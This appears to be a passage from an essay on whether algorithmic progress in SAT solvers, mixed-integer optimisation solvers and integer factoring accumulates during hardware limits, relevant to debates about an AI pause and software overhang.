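| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
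| Knuth's DPLL solver | – | 6 | 6 |
| Knuth's CDCL solver | – | 30 | 98 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 83 | 173 |
| Lingeling | 2013 | 85 | 186 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |
| Lingeling | 2019 | 67 | 178 |

Twenty years of hardware improvements did not let the DPLL solver solve any more problems. If the time needed doubles with each extra variable, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables.

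With clause learning, solvers solved 24 more problems on the old computer and 92 more on the new one. It therefore looks like a scale-dependent improvement. Unlike the Transformer example earlier, though, it was already easy to notice at small scale, where it multiplied the number of solved problems by five, so programmers limited to 1999 computers would have had good reason to adopt it.

The later rows give less support to the idea that software gains transfer in full between old and new computers. MapleSat19, which won the main solver competition in 2019, was level with Glucose on the new computer. On the old one it solved 33 fewer problems than Glucose, and fewer than the version of MiniSat from eleven years earlier. The 2019 version of Lingeling solved fewer problems than the 2013 version on both computers, 18 fewer on the old one and 8 fewer on the new one.

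Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for MapleSat19's result. They found no sign that it was running out of memory. They suspect data structures designed for large caches (fast memory close to the processor), its policies on learning and restarts, and tuning to modern machines in general. CaDiCaL, also a 2019 solver, still solved 100 problems on the old computer, so not every solver from that year did badly there.

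These results probably understate how much algorithmic progress would have accumulated during a hardware pause. Developers who still had 1999 computers in 2019 would have tuned their programs to those computers, as Christiano pointed out for chess. But they would also have worked more slowly. Solver developers test new ideas on past competition problems. A recent set has 400 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, so a full test can take up to 23 days of processor time. On a computer several times slower, it could take months. Like the chess experiment, this one doesn't account for that delay.

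### Thirty years of winners on one machine

For *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues collected 24 solvers dating from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners. They repaired the old code where necessary and ran every solver on the same type of computer from 2016, using six sets of competition problems dating from 2002 to 2022. The results show how the software gains were spread over time, which a comparison of two machines and two periods can't. Because the hardware was constant, they can't show whether the gains would hold on older machines.

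Newer solvers beat older ones on all six sets, with small exceptions. Improvement was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years.

The clearest jump came in 2005 and 2006 with preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search begins. In 2005, a preprocessor called SatElite combined with the solver MiniSat won the competition by a big margin and beat MiniSat alone. Many later winners used the same approach, and by 2008 MiniSat had preprocessing built in.

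A second jump is harder to date because its timing depends on the problems used for testing. It appears with the 2016 winner on the older problem sets and with the 2019 winner on the 2021 and 2022 sets. A discontinuity measured on one set therefore needs checking on another.

Biere and colleagues attribute this second jump partly to local search, in which a program starts with a value for every variable and changes the values one at a time to satisfy more clauses. Fichte and colleagues mention that the earliest public collection of solvers still online already contains local search programs. Developers did not combine local search with clause learning in a way that won competitions until about 2019. Local search is a better candidate for a stored idea than most, though anyone could have used it earlier.

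The museum began partly as an answer to Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who had each said that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. They created Grasp, the solver that introduced CDCL, so they may have set a high standard for a breakthrough. The museum's data are compatible with a milder version of their view, that solvers kept improving but mostly by refining one basic method.

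The museum paper's four authors all have a stake in the competitions, as they acknowledge. Tuning is a more technical concern. The 2022 winner is a modified version of the 2021 winner, and its developers could practise on the 2021 problems. It beats the 2021 winner on those problems, but in the museum's rerun the 2021 winner comes first on the 2022 problems, which were new to both. At least some of that year's apparent progress was therefore adaptation to known problems.

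Gains don't always carry over to other uses of a solver either. Biere and colleagues cite a study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva that compared winners from 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat on the related task of finding values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. The newer solvers were no better except on two families of problems. In a later study of a different task, however, CaDiCaL, a newer solver, did far better than MiniSat.

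### Was clause learning available earlier?

Solver developers call the arrival of clause learning the "CDCL revolution" and usually date it to around 2000, but its central idea was older. The solver Grasp had clause learning by 1996 or 1997. In the 1970s, Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman wrote a program for analysing electrical circuits that recorded failed combinations of assumptions so that it wouldn't try them again.

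Chaff, released in 2001, made the method popular. It added watched literals, a way of storing clauses that lets the solver ignore most of them whenever a variable receives a value. It also had a rule for choosing the next variable that took little computation. Grasp had chosen values to satisfy as many clauses as possible, which was slow to compute at every step.

The museum's rankings suggest that clause learning was not enough without these additions. Chaff beats Grasp on all six problem sets. Grasp beats Boehm1, a 1992 solver without clause learning, on the sets from 2002 and 2011, but comes last of all 24 solvers on the four newer ones, including the 2022 set in a chart from a talk by Biere. Boehm1 also ranks above Chaff on two of the newer sets. The evidence from the newer sets is weaker, because their problems are probably so hard for all these early programs that a handful of easy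 cases decides the order.

Clause learning was published at least four years before it had a large effect. Hardware doesn't seem to have caused the delay, since Knuth's CDCL solver already far outperformed his DPLL solver on a 1999 computer, although his program benefits from ideas that came after Grasp. Developers still lacked a few inventions that would make clause learning fast enough. A pause in the use of large computers would not have created this stock of unused ideas, nor was one needed for developers to start using them.

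Chaff's ideas spread quickly. Limmat, the 2002 winner, adopted them when the source code of zChaff, a version of Chaff, was not available. Rapid restarts, which helped another solver win in 2007, also became standard in later solvers. There was a competition nearly every year and nothing stopped people from copying, so they soon adopted good methods.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

While programmers were making solvers faster in practice, theorists were studying how fast any solver could be in the worst case. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999 for 3-SAT, the version of the problem with three variables or negated variables in each clause. They conjectured that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra variables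 would double the minimum time.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving aside a factor that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, it is

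2^(O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*))

The O hides a constant factor. As *n* grows, √log *n* eventually exceeds log log *n* by any constant factor, so the exponent divided by *n* approaches zero and no constant *c* can work. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and it handles clauses of any fixed length. A computer has checked a proof, written in the proof language Lean, of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The result also refutes a stronger hypothesis about longer clauses. The many lower bounds for other problems that theorists had derived from the two hypotheses therefore lose their basis.

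Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proves a similar result and also includes a Lean proof. An internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, eleven days before publication.

None of this makes a working solver faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider, who also worked on the Time Leap experiment, calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that the version of the new algorithm attaining the bound above is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The version in the main text needs an even larger formula before it does anything else. The universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, or roughly 2^266, so the algorithm tries every possibility on any formula that could fit into a computer, and a thirty-year-old DPLL program would often do better.

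Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, uses the established name "galactic algorithms" for methods that outperform others only on problems too large for anyone to run. He blames them on the habit of judging algorithms by their behaviour as problems grow without limit. Clause learning is the opposite case, since tests by Fichte and colleagues show large gains, although they note that there is still no good theoretical understanding of why solvers perform as they do in practice. A theoretical advance made during a pause might therefore add nothing to the software overhang, and the only way to find out is to run the method on problems of the size people will use.

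Later versions of the refutation might conceivably be more practical, because other researchers have been simplifying it. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs within days, aiming for simplicity instead of the best bound, and Cook reported a simpler one a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Within 24 hours of the first refutations, Isaac Rudich and Louis-Martin Rousseau had also adapted the counting method to prove a better worst-case bound for factoring (*Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾*, 2026). But nobody seems to have reported a faster SAT solver based on any of this work.

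## Optimisation solvers: the backlog of theory released in the late 1990s

Clause learning took at least four years to spread after its publication. In optimisation, some ideas took almost forty years to reach commercial programs, and then one company added a collection of them in a single release. Of all the software fields with long records, optimisation comes closest to a software overhang, and later tests on fixed hardware give a rough estimate of the jump in performance.

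### Linear and integer programs

Suppose a baker wants to make as many cakes and pies as possible. A cake takes two hours in the oven and one at the bench, while a pie takes one hour in the oven and two at the bench. The oven and the bench are each free for four hours. With *x* cakes and *y* pies, the problem is to

maximise *x* + *y*, subject to 2*x* + *y* ≤ 4 and *x* + 2*y* ≤ 4.

If the baker can sell fractions of cakes and pies, the problem is a linear program (LP), and the best plan is 1⅓ cakes and 1⅓ pies, or 2⅔ items in total. If some or all of the quantities must be whole numbers, it is a mixed-integer program (MIP).

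Solvers often solve linear programs with the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. It moves from corner to corner of the region of possible plans as long as the plan improves. Barrier methods, which became practical after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, go through the middle of the region instead.

Requiring whole numbers makes the problem much harder. The standard approach, branch and bound, first solves the linear program and then splits the problem on a quantity that came out fractional. Here the solver might split the problem into "at least two cakes" and "at most one cake". Two cakes fill the oven, so the first branch gives a total of 2. In the second, the linear program's answer is one cake and one and a half pies, so the solver splits again on the number of pies. Both new branches also give 2, so 2 is the best total. In a large problem, the fractional answers also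 save work, because no whole-number plan in a branch can beat that branch's fractional answer. The solver can drop the branch if it already has a whole-number plan at least as good as that answer.

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra limit that removes fractional plans but no whole-number ones. Adding the baker's two limits gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 8, so *x* + *y* is at most 2⅔. Since the total must be a whole number, it is at most 2. With this cut, the linear program gives the right total without branching. Adding cuts while branching is called branch and cut.

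Presolve simplifies a problem before the search starts. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, gives an example in which *x* and *y* can be any integers, but 2*x* + 2*y* can't exceed 1. Dividing by two and rounding down shows that *x* + *y* can't exceed 0. Without such a step, branch and bound would never finish, because it can always find another fractional solution further from zero.

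### Gomory's cuts, 1957 to 1996

Ralph Gomory worked out a general way to generate cuts in late 1957. *The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts* (Cornuéjols, 2012) recounts that when Gomory told a colleague he could solve linear programs in whole numbers, the colleague replied that it was impossible. Gomory programmed the method on a machine with about 100 characters of memory, where it reliably solved problems with four or five variables. On larger problems at IBM in 1959, its running time became unpredictable. In 1960 he extended the method to problems that mix whole and fractional quantities. Three years later he described these mixed-integer cuts as "almost completely computationally untested".

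Researchers nevertheless regarded them as impractical for the next thirty years. Textbooks of the 1980s said they didn't work well, and a 1991 paper called combining them with a branching search "out of the question" for large problems. Cornuéjols found little evidence in the literature for this view.

Commercial solvers relied on branch and bound instead. According to Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), companies such as British Petroleum were using it on real problems by the late 1960s, and the codes of the early 1970s changed little until the late 1990s. Meanwhile, theorists kept developing cuts, including some for particular kinds of problem. In 1983 and 1987, researchers modified existing commercial solvers to use cuts and presolve, and solved real problems that had looked intractable. Solver vendors still did not change their basic method.

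In 1993 Cornuéjols persuaded a doctoral student, Sebastian Ceria, to test Gomory's mixed-integer cuts on a standard set of problems. Branch and bound solved 55% of the problems alone and 86% with the cuts. The results were not published until 1996. One referee saw nothing new in the paper, and another distrusted the results enough to ask for the code. The associate editor recommended rejection, but the editor overruled him.

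### The jump in CPLEX 6.5

CPLEX was one of the leading commercial solvers of the 1990s. For version 6.5, its developers set out to include as many of the unused ideas as possible. Bixby dates this release to 1998, while Cornuéjols dates the arrival of Gomory's cuts in commercial solvers to 1999.

In late 2007 Bixby tested twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007), on identical computers. He gave each version up to 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, on each of more than 1,800 real problems. For each pair of successive versions, he took the problems that at least one had solved and averaged the ratios of the two versions' solving times.

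| Version | Speed-up over the previous version | Main cause, according to Bixby |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 3.1 | – |
| 3.0 (1994) | almost 5.5 | A mature dual simplex method |
| 6.0 | little or none | – |
| 6.5 (1998) | over 10 | The theoretical backlog |
| All eleven steps together | 29,530 | – |

The seven steps missing from the table must have averaged about a factor of 2 each, so version 6.5 was an unusually large step in a series that was already rising fast.

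We can express the tenfold jump in years, using the measure defined earlier. Versions 2.1 and 3.0 alone made CPLEX 17 times faster, or 50% a year over the seven years to 1998. At that rate, a tenfold jump is worth 5.7 years of progress. The discontinuity is smaller than that, because we have to subtract the time since version 6.0 and because other early versions probably contributed too. So a backlog that had been growing since about 1960 produced a jump of less than six years, which is below the ten-year threshold AI Impacts uses for noting a discontinuity.

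The total of 29,530 needs more caution than the individual steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby was by then the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, and had an incentive to show rapid progress. It also notes that the time limit makes old versions look better than they were, because a problem that might have taken a year counts as eight hours.

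Another difficulty with multiplying the steps together is that each step uses a different selection of problems. Andrea Lodi compared versions 1.2 and 11.0 directly and found an average speed-up of only 67.9. That figure is surely too low, because version 1.2 solved just 15% of the problems within the time limit, against 67% for version 11.0. But the gap between 67.9 and the multiplied figure of 29,530 shows how much the estimate depends on how problems that the old version never finished are counted.

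A later experiment indicates how much of the new solver's strength came from the old theory. Bixby and four colleagues took the 2002 version of CPLEX and switched off one feature at a time. On 106 problems, removing all the cuts made it 54 times slower and removing presolve made it 11 times slower. Removing any other feature they tested made it at most 3 times slower. Among the eight kinds of cut, removing Gomory's mixed-integer cuts had the largest effect, making the solver 2.5 times slower. The slowdowns from removing each kind separately multiply to only about 10, well below 54, presumably because the remaining cuts partly compensate for the missing one.

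### Why the ideas went unused

Slow linear programming explains part of the delay. A branch-and-cut solver must solve a slightly altered linear program after every cut and split, often thousands of times in one search. The dual simplex method suits this work because it can start from the previous answer. Carlton Lemke proposed it in 1954, but developers only turned it into a strong general-purpose method in the 1990s, so the 1994 jump also drew on an old idea.

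Linear programming as a whole became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004 through better algorithms, while computers became 1,600 times faster. In one extreme example, Bixby ran three versions of CPLEX on the same 2 GHz computer, each using Dantzig's original form of the simplex method. On a production-planning problem with 401,640 constraints, the 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59 seconds. Grace thought this example was very likely chosen for its large speed-up.

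Rounding errors were another obstacle, because they can make a cut slightly wrong, and a slightly wrong cut can remove the best solution. Cornuéjols says the 1993 experiment worked partly because LP solvers had become more stable by the early 1990s. Practitioners still find that solvers occasionally cut off the best solution despite precautions.

His other two reasons concern how the cuts were used, not hardware or linear programming. Gomory added one cut at a time and didn't branch, whereas Ceria added all the available cuts together and branched. Researchers had believed that combining these cuts with branching couldn't work, because a cut derived in one branch may not be valid in another. *Gomory cuts revisited* (1996), which reported Ceria's results, showed that a simple adjustment called lifting fixes this.

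The old programs also made experiments awkward. Most were closed systems, written in machine-specific code, that other programs could not easily call. Two researchers working on the travelling salesman problem in the 1980s complained that IBM's package was badly suited to adding cuts. CPLEX was available from the start as a library that people could build into their own software. Writing such software is still laborious. The 2025 release that Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) describe in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* includes the first open-source delta debugger for MIP solvers, a tool that shrinks a problem on which a solver fails until the cause is easier to find.

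The experiments of 1983 and 1987 are the best evidence on which of these obstacles mattered most. They showed that cuts and presolve worked on the computers of the day, inside existing commercial programs and before most of the gains in linear programming. From then on, the main obstacles seem to have been mistaken beliefs and a lack of effort by the companies. Weak computers and unstable LP solvers are a more plausible explanation for the delay in the preceding twenty years.

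Algorithmic gains did accumulate, and a developer applied many of them at once, so the episode fits the overhang claim better than anything in chess or SAT solving. But nobody had forbidden their use, and because the theory was public, any company could have tried it on full-sized problems in any year. During an AI pause, developers would know that better methods were valuable and would presumably look for them at whatever scale the rules allowed, so they would be less likely to overlook a good idea for thirty years. However, the rules might prevent the kind of full-scale test that finally changed minds about Gomory's cuts.

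The size of a theoretical backlog is also hard to judge in advance. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The simplex method has no such guarantee. Researchers considered the proof a fundamental advance, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation has performed satisfactorily in practice. Someone who read the literature on the ellipsoid method and Gomory's cuts in 1985 would probably have expected more from the ellipsoid method.

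### Did progress slow afterwards?

If the backlog had been the main source of progress, improvement should have slowed once developers had used it up. The evidence on whether it slowed is mixed.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier tests of CPLEX that suggest progress slowed. From 1997 to 2002, a period that includes version 6.5, CPLEX became about 12 times faster on MIPs on average, or 64% a year. From 2002 to 2012 it became 4.7 times faster, or 17% a year. However, the two tests used different problems, and in the later one the old version ran out of time on 732 of 2,928 problems, so the true gain for 2002 to 2012 was larger than measured.

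Gurobi's results suggest that fast progress continued for longer. Its first version, in 2009, was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0. By 2015 Gurobi had become 38.6 times faster on fixed hardware, or roughly 75% a year, according to Bixby's slides. These are a company's measurements of its own product, and they differ somewhat between sources. The gain up to version 5.0 is a factor of 12.8 in the slides and 16.2 in Bixby's 2012 history.

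Multiplying this by the earlier gains gives a total gain since 1991 of a factor of about 1.1 million. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reproduces a later chart by Bixby, in which the gain from 1990 to 2019 is a factor of 3.5 million. The last four years would then have contributed a factor of about three, or 32% a year. Progress therefore probably slowed, but much of the slowing came long after 1998, and solver developers were clearly finding new improvements as well as using old ones.

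### Hardware and software from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues measured hardware and software separately. For software, they compared the best result from any of three solvers from 2000 to 2003 with the best from any of five recent ones. The older group included CPLEX 7.0, so the baseline already included the 1998 jump.

To measure hardware progress, they ran unchanged old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern eight-core processor. The modern machine was about 20 times faster, though the factor ranged from 7 to more than 45 depending on the problem and how busy the processor was. To measure software progress, they ran old and new solvers on the modern machine. In the table, a factor of two counts as one doubling.

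| | Hardware | Software | Combined | Software's share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20 | 9 | 180 | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programs | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 57% |

The factor of 50 amounts to 22% a year, far below Bixby's rates. Much of the difference comes from the choice of problems, since Koch and colleagues calculated the factor from only the 105 of their 339 MIPs that both groups could solve within a day.

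Koch and colleagues warn that the factor of 50 leaves out the most important progress. Of the 240 problems in the newest test set, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers finished these in 104 seconds on average. Counting each failure as the full time limit would include these problems in the speed-up, but the result would then depend on the limit. With a limit of one hour the speed-up on this set is 37, and with 24 hours it is 335. Counting each failure as a hundred times the 24-hour limit would raise it to 8,125. They therefore report the factor of 50 and the 149 newly solvable problems separately.

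Other biases favour the new programs. Solver companies have tuned their products on these public test sets, and people tend to add problems to the collections because existing solvers struggle with them.

Faster hardware would not have helped much with the 149 problems. Running the old solvers for a day instead of two hours solved only 14 more problems. The old DPLL program for SAT had a similar limit. If algorithmic research had stopped in 2001 while computers kept improving, most of these problems would probably still be unsolved.

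The gains from software are also largest on the hardest problems. In the comparison of 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX, the average speed-up was 12-fold overall but 528-fold on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Choosing problems because the old version was slow on them exaggerates this contrast somewhat. Still, developers with limited computing power would easily have noticed such gains, because a problem that once took 27 hours now took about three minutes. The Transformer's advantage would be harder to notice with limited computing power, since it shows fully only in large runs.

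Nobody seems to have properly tested new solvers on old machines against old solvers on new machines. Bixby states in his slides that a 2015 solver on a 1991 machine would beat a 1991 solver on a 2015 machine by a factor of about 400. He seems to have calculated this by dividing the software gain of 1.1 million by a hardware gain of roughly 2,800, which assumes that the new solver would keep its whole advantage on the old machine. Koch and colleagues found that current solvers won't run on the old computers, because the solvers rely on 64-bit processors and newer instructions.

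Some indirect evidence suggests that many of the gains would remain on older machines. Cuts, presolve and similar techniques mostly reduce the number of branches a solver has to explore. The new solvers finished 25 of the 339 problems without branching, compared with 2 for the old ones. Extra processor cores help mainly by exploring more branches at the same time, so they help little when few branches remain. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithmic progress no longer reinforce each other as they once did.

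### Linear programming on graphics processors

Linear programming has depended more on hardware. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004, and Gurobi still reported little progress in its 2017 slides. About 2% of real MIPs could not be solved because their linear programs took too long.

The largest problems did become much easier to solve, mostly because computers had more memory and processor cores. When researchers published a problem called zib03 in 2008, with 29 million variables, no program could solve it. A year later, CPLEX solved it in 139 days. Koch and colleagues report that modern programs need 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and 2 terabytes of memory.

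Graphics processors, which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once, became widely available during the 2010s, but as of 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them. These chips work best on tables with few zeros. The tables in optimisation problems are almost all zeros, and the simplex and barrier methods depend on skipping them efficiently. This was a hardware overhang in the older sense, caused by missing software rather than by a pause.

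First-order methods suit graphics processors better. They start with a rough solution and improve it in many quick steps, each of which mainly multiplies the table of constraints by a list of numbers. The processor can divide this work among its many cores. The best-known example, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, was familiar in image processing by 2011. A team at Google adapted it to linear programming in 2021, and Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang published a version for graphics processors in 2023. Factoring software also moved to graphics processors in 2026. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, a survey from 2026, lists graphics-processor acceleration among the field's newer techniques.

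Hardware played a larger part in the apparent delay between theory and use from 2011 to 2023 than in the later years of the Gomory delay. First-order methods need many steps to reach a precise answer, which makes them less attractive on an ordinary processor, where the simplex and barrier methods are strong. Researchers limited to the computers of 2001 would have had less reason to develop them.

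Faster linear programming doesn't automatically make mixed-integer programs faster to solve. A branching search needs an answer at a corner of the region of possible plans so that the simplex method can continue from it. Barrier methods therefore finish with a step called crossover, which moves their answer to a corner, and first-order methods need something similar before a branching search. Bixby noted in 2012 that crossover has to run sequentially and was taking up a growing share of the total time as other parts of the calculation were spread across more cores.

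## Factoring records from 1991 to 2020: a ten-year gap

Researchers have competed for decades to factor the largest number they can into primes. The record rose steadily until December 2009, did not change for ten years while work on the methods continued, and then rose twice within three months. The chess and solver histories have no such gap. Although nobody imposed it, the gap resembles a halt to large runs closely enough to test whether accumulated algorithmic gains appear as a jump.

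### The RSA challenge numbers

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring. Each key contains a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can break the key. Scientific American reports that in 1991 the company founded by RSA's three inventors published a list of such numbers and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The company made each number from two random primes of about the same length. According to Cowie, Dodson and colleagues in *A World Wide Number Field Sieve Factoring Record*, it then discarded the primes so that even its own employees didn't know the answers. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* counts 54 numbers, with between 100 and 617 digits. The contest ended in 2007, but researchers still use the numbers as targets.

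The names are confusing because some give the number's length in decimal digits and others in bits (binary digits). A decimal digit is worth about 3.32 bits. RSA-768 has 768 bits but only 232 digits, so it is smaller than RSA-240, which has 240 digits, or 795 bits.

### How the number field sieve works

Record-setters since 1991 have used first the quadratic sieve and then the number field sieve. Both methods factor a number *N* by finding two numbers *x* and *y* whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by *N*. Then *N* divides (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*), and at least half the time *x* − *y* shares a factor with *N* other than 1 and *N* itself.

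For *N* = 1,649, dividing 41² by *N* leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, we can use *x* = 114 and *y* = 80. Their difference, 34, shares the factor 17 with *N*, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97. The remainders 32 and 200 were easy to combine into a square because their only prime factors are 2 and 5. Numbers with only small prime factors are called smooth, and most of the work consists of finding them.

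Small numbers are more often smooth than large ones. The quadratic sieve must find smooth numbers about half as long as *N*, while the number field sieve needs only much shorter ones. The number field sieve works in four steps.

1. **Choose polynomials.** The program needs two polynomials that both give a multiple of *N* at the same whole number. One way is to write *N* in another base. In base 11, 1,649 is 11³ + 2 × 11² + 6 × 11 + 10, so *x*³ + 2*x*² + 6*x* + 10 and *x* − 11 will do. Some pairs produce many more smooth values than others, so teams search for good ones.
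2. **Collect relations by sieving.** Each pair of whole numbers (*a*, *b*) gives one value from each polynomial, and the pair counts as a relation if both values are smooth. Multiples of a prime occur at regular intervals, so the program can mark them off in a table instead of dividing every value. For RSA-240, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm*, collected 8.9 billion relations.
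3. **Solve a matrix.** Each relation becomes a row, with a column for roughly every prime, and the entries record which primes appear an odd number of times. The program looks for a set of rows in which every prime appears an even number of times overall, because their product is then a square. The RSA-240 matrix had 282 million rows, but only about 200 non-zero entries in each.
4. **Take a square root.** This gives *x* and *y*, and then the factors.

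The expected running time is

exp[(1.923 + o(1)) × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)],

where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9 and o(1) is an error that vanishes as *N* grows. For the quadratic sieve, the constant is 1 and both exponents are 1/2. Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues (2010), in *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus*, call the number field sieve the only practical method so far to get below 1/2.

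Nobody knows the error term well enough to predict a running time from the formula alone, so researchers drop it and use the formula to compare numbers of similar size. By this comparison, a 795-bit number is 2.25 times as hard to factor as a 768-bit number, and an 829-bit number is 6.1 times as hard.

### The change of method in the 1990s

The table lists the main records but leaves out three small steps between 2002 and 2005. A MIPS-year is a year's work at a million instructions per second. A core-year is a year's work for one processor core, so the amount of computation it represents depends on the processor.

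| Number | Date | Digits | Bits | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-120 | June 1993 | 120 | 397 | – |
| RSA-129 | April 1994 | 129 | 426 | 5,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-130 | April 1996 | 130 | 430 | 1,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-140 | February 1999 | 140 | 463 | 2,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-155 | August 1999 | 155 | 512 | 8,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-576 | December 2003 | 174 | 576 | – |
| RSA-200 | May 2005 | 200 | 663 | – |
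| RSA-768 | December 2009 | 232 | 768 | almost 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | December 2019 | 240 | 795 | 953 core-years |
| RSA-250 | February 2020 | 250 | 829 | 2,700 core-years |

RSA-130 was the first of these records set with the number field sieve. It was only one digit longer than the record set two years earlier, while the average gain from 1988 to 2009 was about six digits a year, according to AI Impacts. But RSA-130 took only a fifth of the computing that RSA-129 had taken, according to figures in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms* (Brent, 2000). Lenstra (1996) estimated in *Factorization of RSA-130* that it would have taken only a tenth if all the machines had had enough memory.

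If the team had spent the full 5,000 MIPS-years, five to ten times what it actually used, the formula suggests it could have factored a number of 142 to 147 digits. That would have represented two to three years of ordinary progress, made two years after the previous record, so the discontinuity would have been at most one year.

The number field sieve is also a clear case of a scale-dependent improvement. Brent says it overtakes the quadratic sieve at about 110 digits. At 130 digits it needed only a fifth to a tenth as much computation, and Cowie and colleagues expected its sieving to need less than a twentieth as much at 155. As with the Transformer, researchers working only at small scales would have had trouble seeing its value. According to *Factoring*, a text from the 1990s, mathematicians in 1989 would have said the general method would never be practical, and in 1992 they would have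 recommended it only above 130 to 150 digits.

Like clause learning in SAT solvers, the method needed several supporting inventions. Brent lists better ways to choose polynomials, solve the matrix and take the square root. Better polynomials alone brought more than a tenfold improvement for numbers of 140 to 155 digits.

The sharpest jump in the series did not come from a new method. In May 2005, according to *Integer Factoring Records*, one team factored a 176-digit number and another factored RSA-200 a week later. AI Impacts estimates that the second step equaled around five years of progress. Measured from RSA-576, which was factored seventeen months earlier, the jump is still about three years. As with Rybka 3 in chess, no pause came before the jump.

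### From 768 bits to 829

Kleinjung and colleagues factored RSA-768 on 12 December 2009. The work would have taken almost 2,000 years on one core of a 2.2 GHz Opteron processor. Sieving accounted for about 1,500 of those years, roughly twice what was strictly necessary, because the team collected extra relations to make the matrix step easier.

Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-240 ten years later. On 2.1 GHz Xeon Gold processors, they used 76 core-years to choose polynomials, 794 for sieving and 83 for the matrix. The often-quoted figure of 900 core-years is a rounded total for sieving and the matrix only. The same team finished RSA-250 in February 2020 with the same software. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reproduces the announcement, which mentions tens of thousands of machines and a few months of work. The RSA-250 record stood until September 2026.

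| Period | Bits gained | Years | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 to RSA-768 | 256 | 10.3 | 24.8 |
| RSA-768 to RSA-240 | 27 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| RSA-768 to RSA-250 | 61 | 10.2 | 6.0 |

At the old rate, the record would have reached about 1,015 bits by December 2019. RSA-240 added 1.1 years of progress at that rate after a ten-year gap, a discontinuity of −8.9 years. The discontinuity for RSA-250, also measured from RSA-768, is −7.8 years.

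A straight line may be the wrong trend, since each extra bit costs more computing. Brent fitted a curve in 2000 that allows for this. If *D* is the number of digits and *Y* the year,

*Y* = 13.24 × *D*^(1/3) + 1928.6.

The curve puts a 232-digit record in December 2009, the month RSA-768 was factored. It puts a 240-digit record in late 2010 and a 250-digit record at the start of 2012. By this measure too, the two later records came eight or nine years late.

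RSA-250 came only three months after RSA-240 and added 34 bits, a gain that would normally have taken more than a year. The extra computing explains this jump, which could otherwise be mistaken for catch-up growth. By the formula, RSA-250 is about 2.7 times as hard as RSA-240, and it took 2.8 times as many core-years.

### Separating better software from faster machines

RSA-250 was 6.1 times as hard as RSA-768 but took 1.35 times as many core-years, so each core-year achieved about 4.5 times as much. Faster cores must account for part of that gain, and the extra sieving in 2009 makes the old software look worse than it was, so the software gain over the decade was probably less than 4.5-fold.

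Boudot and colleagues avoided this calculation, saying that a comparison with RSA-768 "would have very limited meaning". They instead used a related problem, the discrete logarithm. Given a prime *p* and two numbers *g* and *y*, the task is to find an exponent *x* such that *g*^*x* leaves the remainder *y* when divided by *p*. A variant of the number field sieve solves this problem, and the team set a 795-bit record for it as well as factoring RSA-240.

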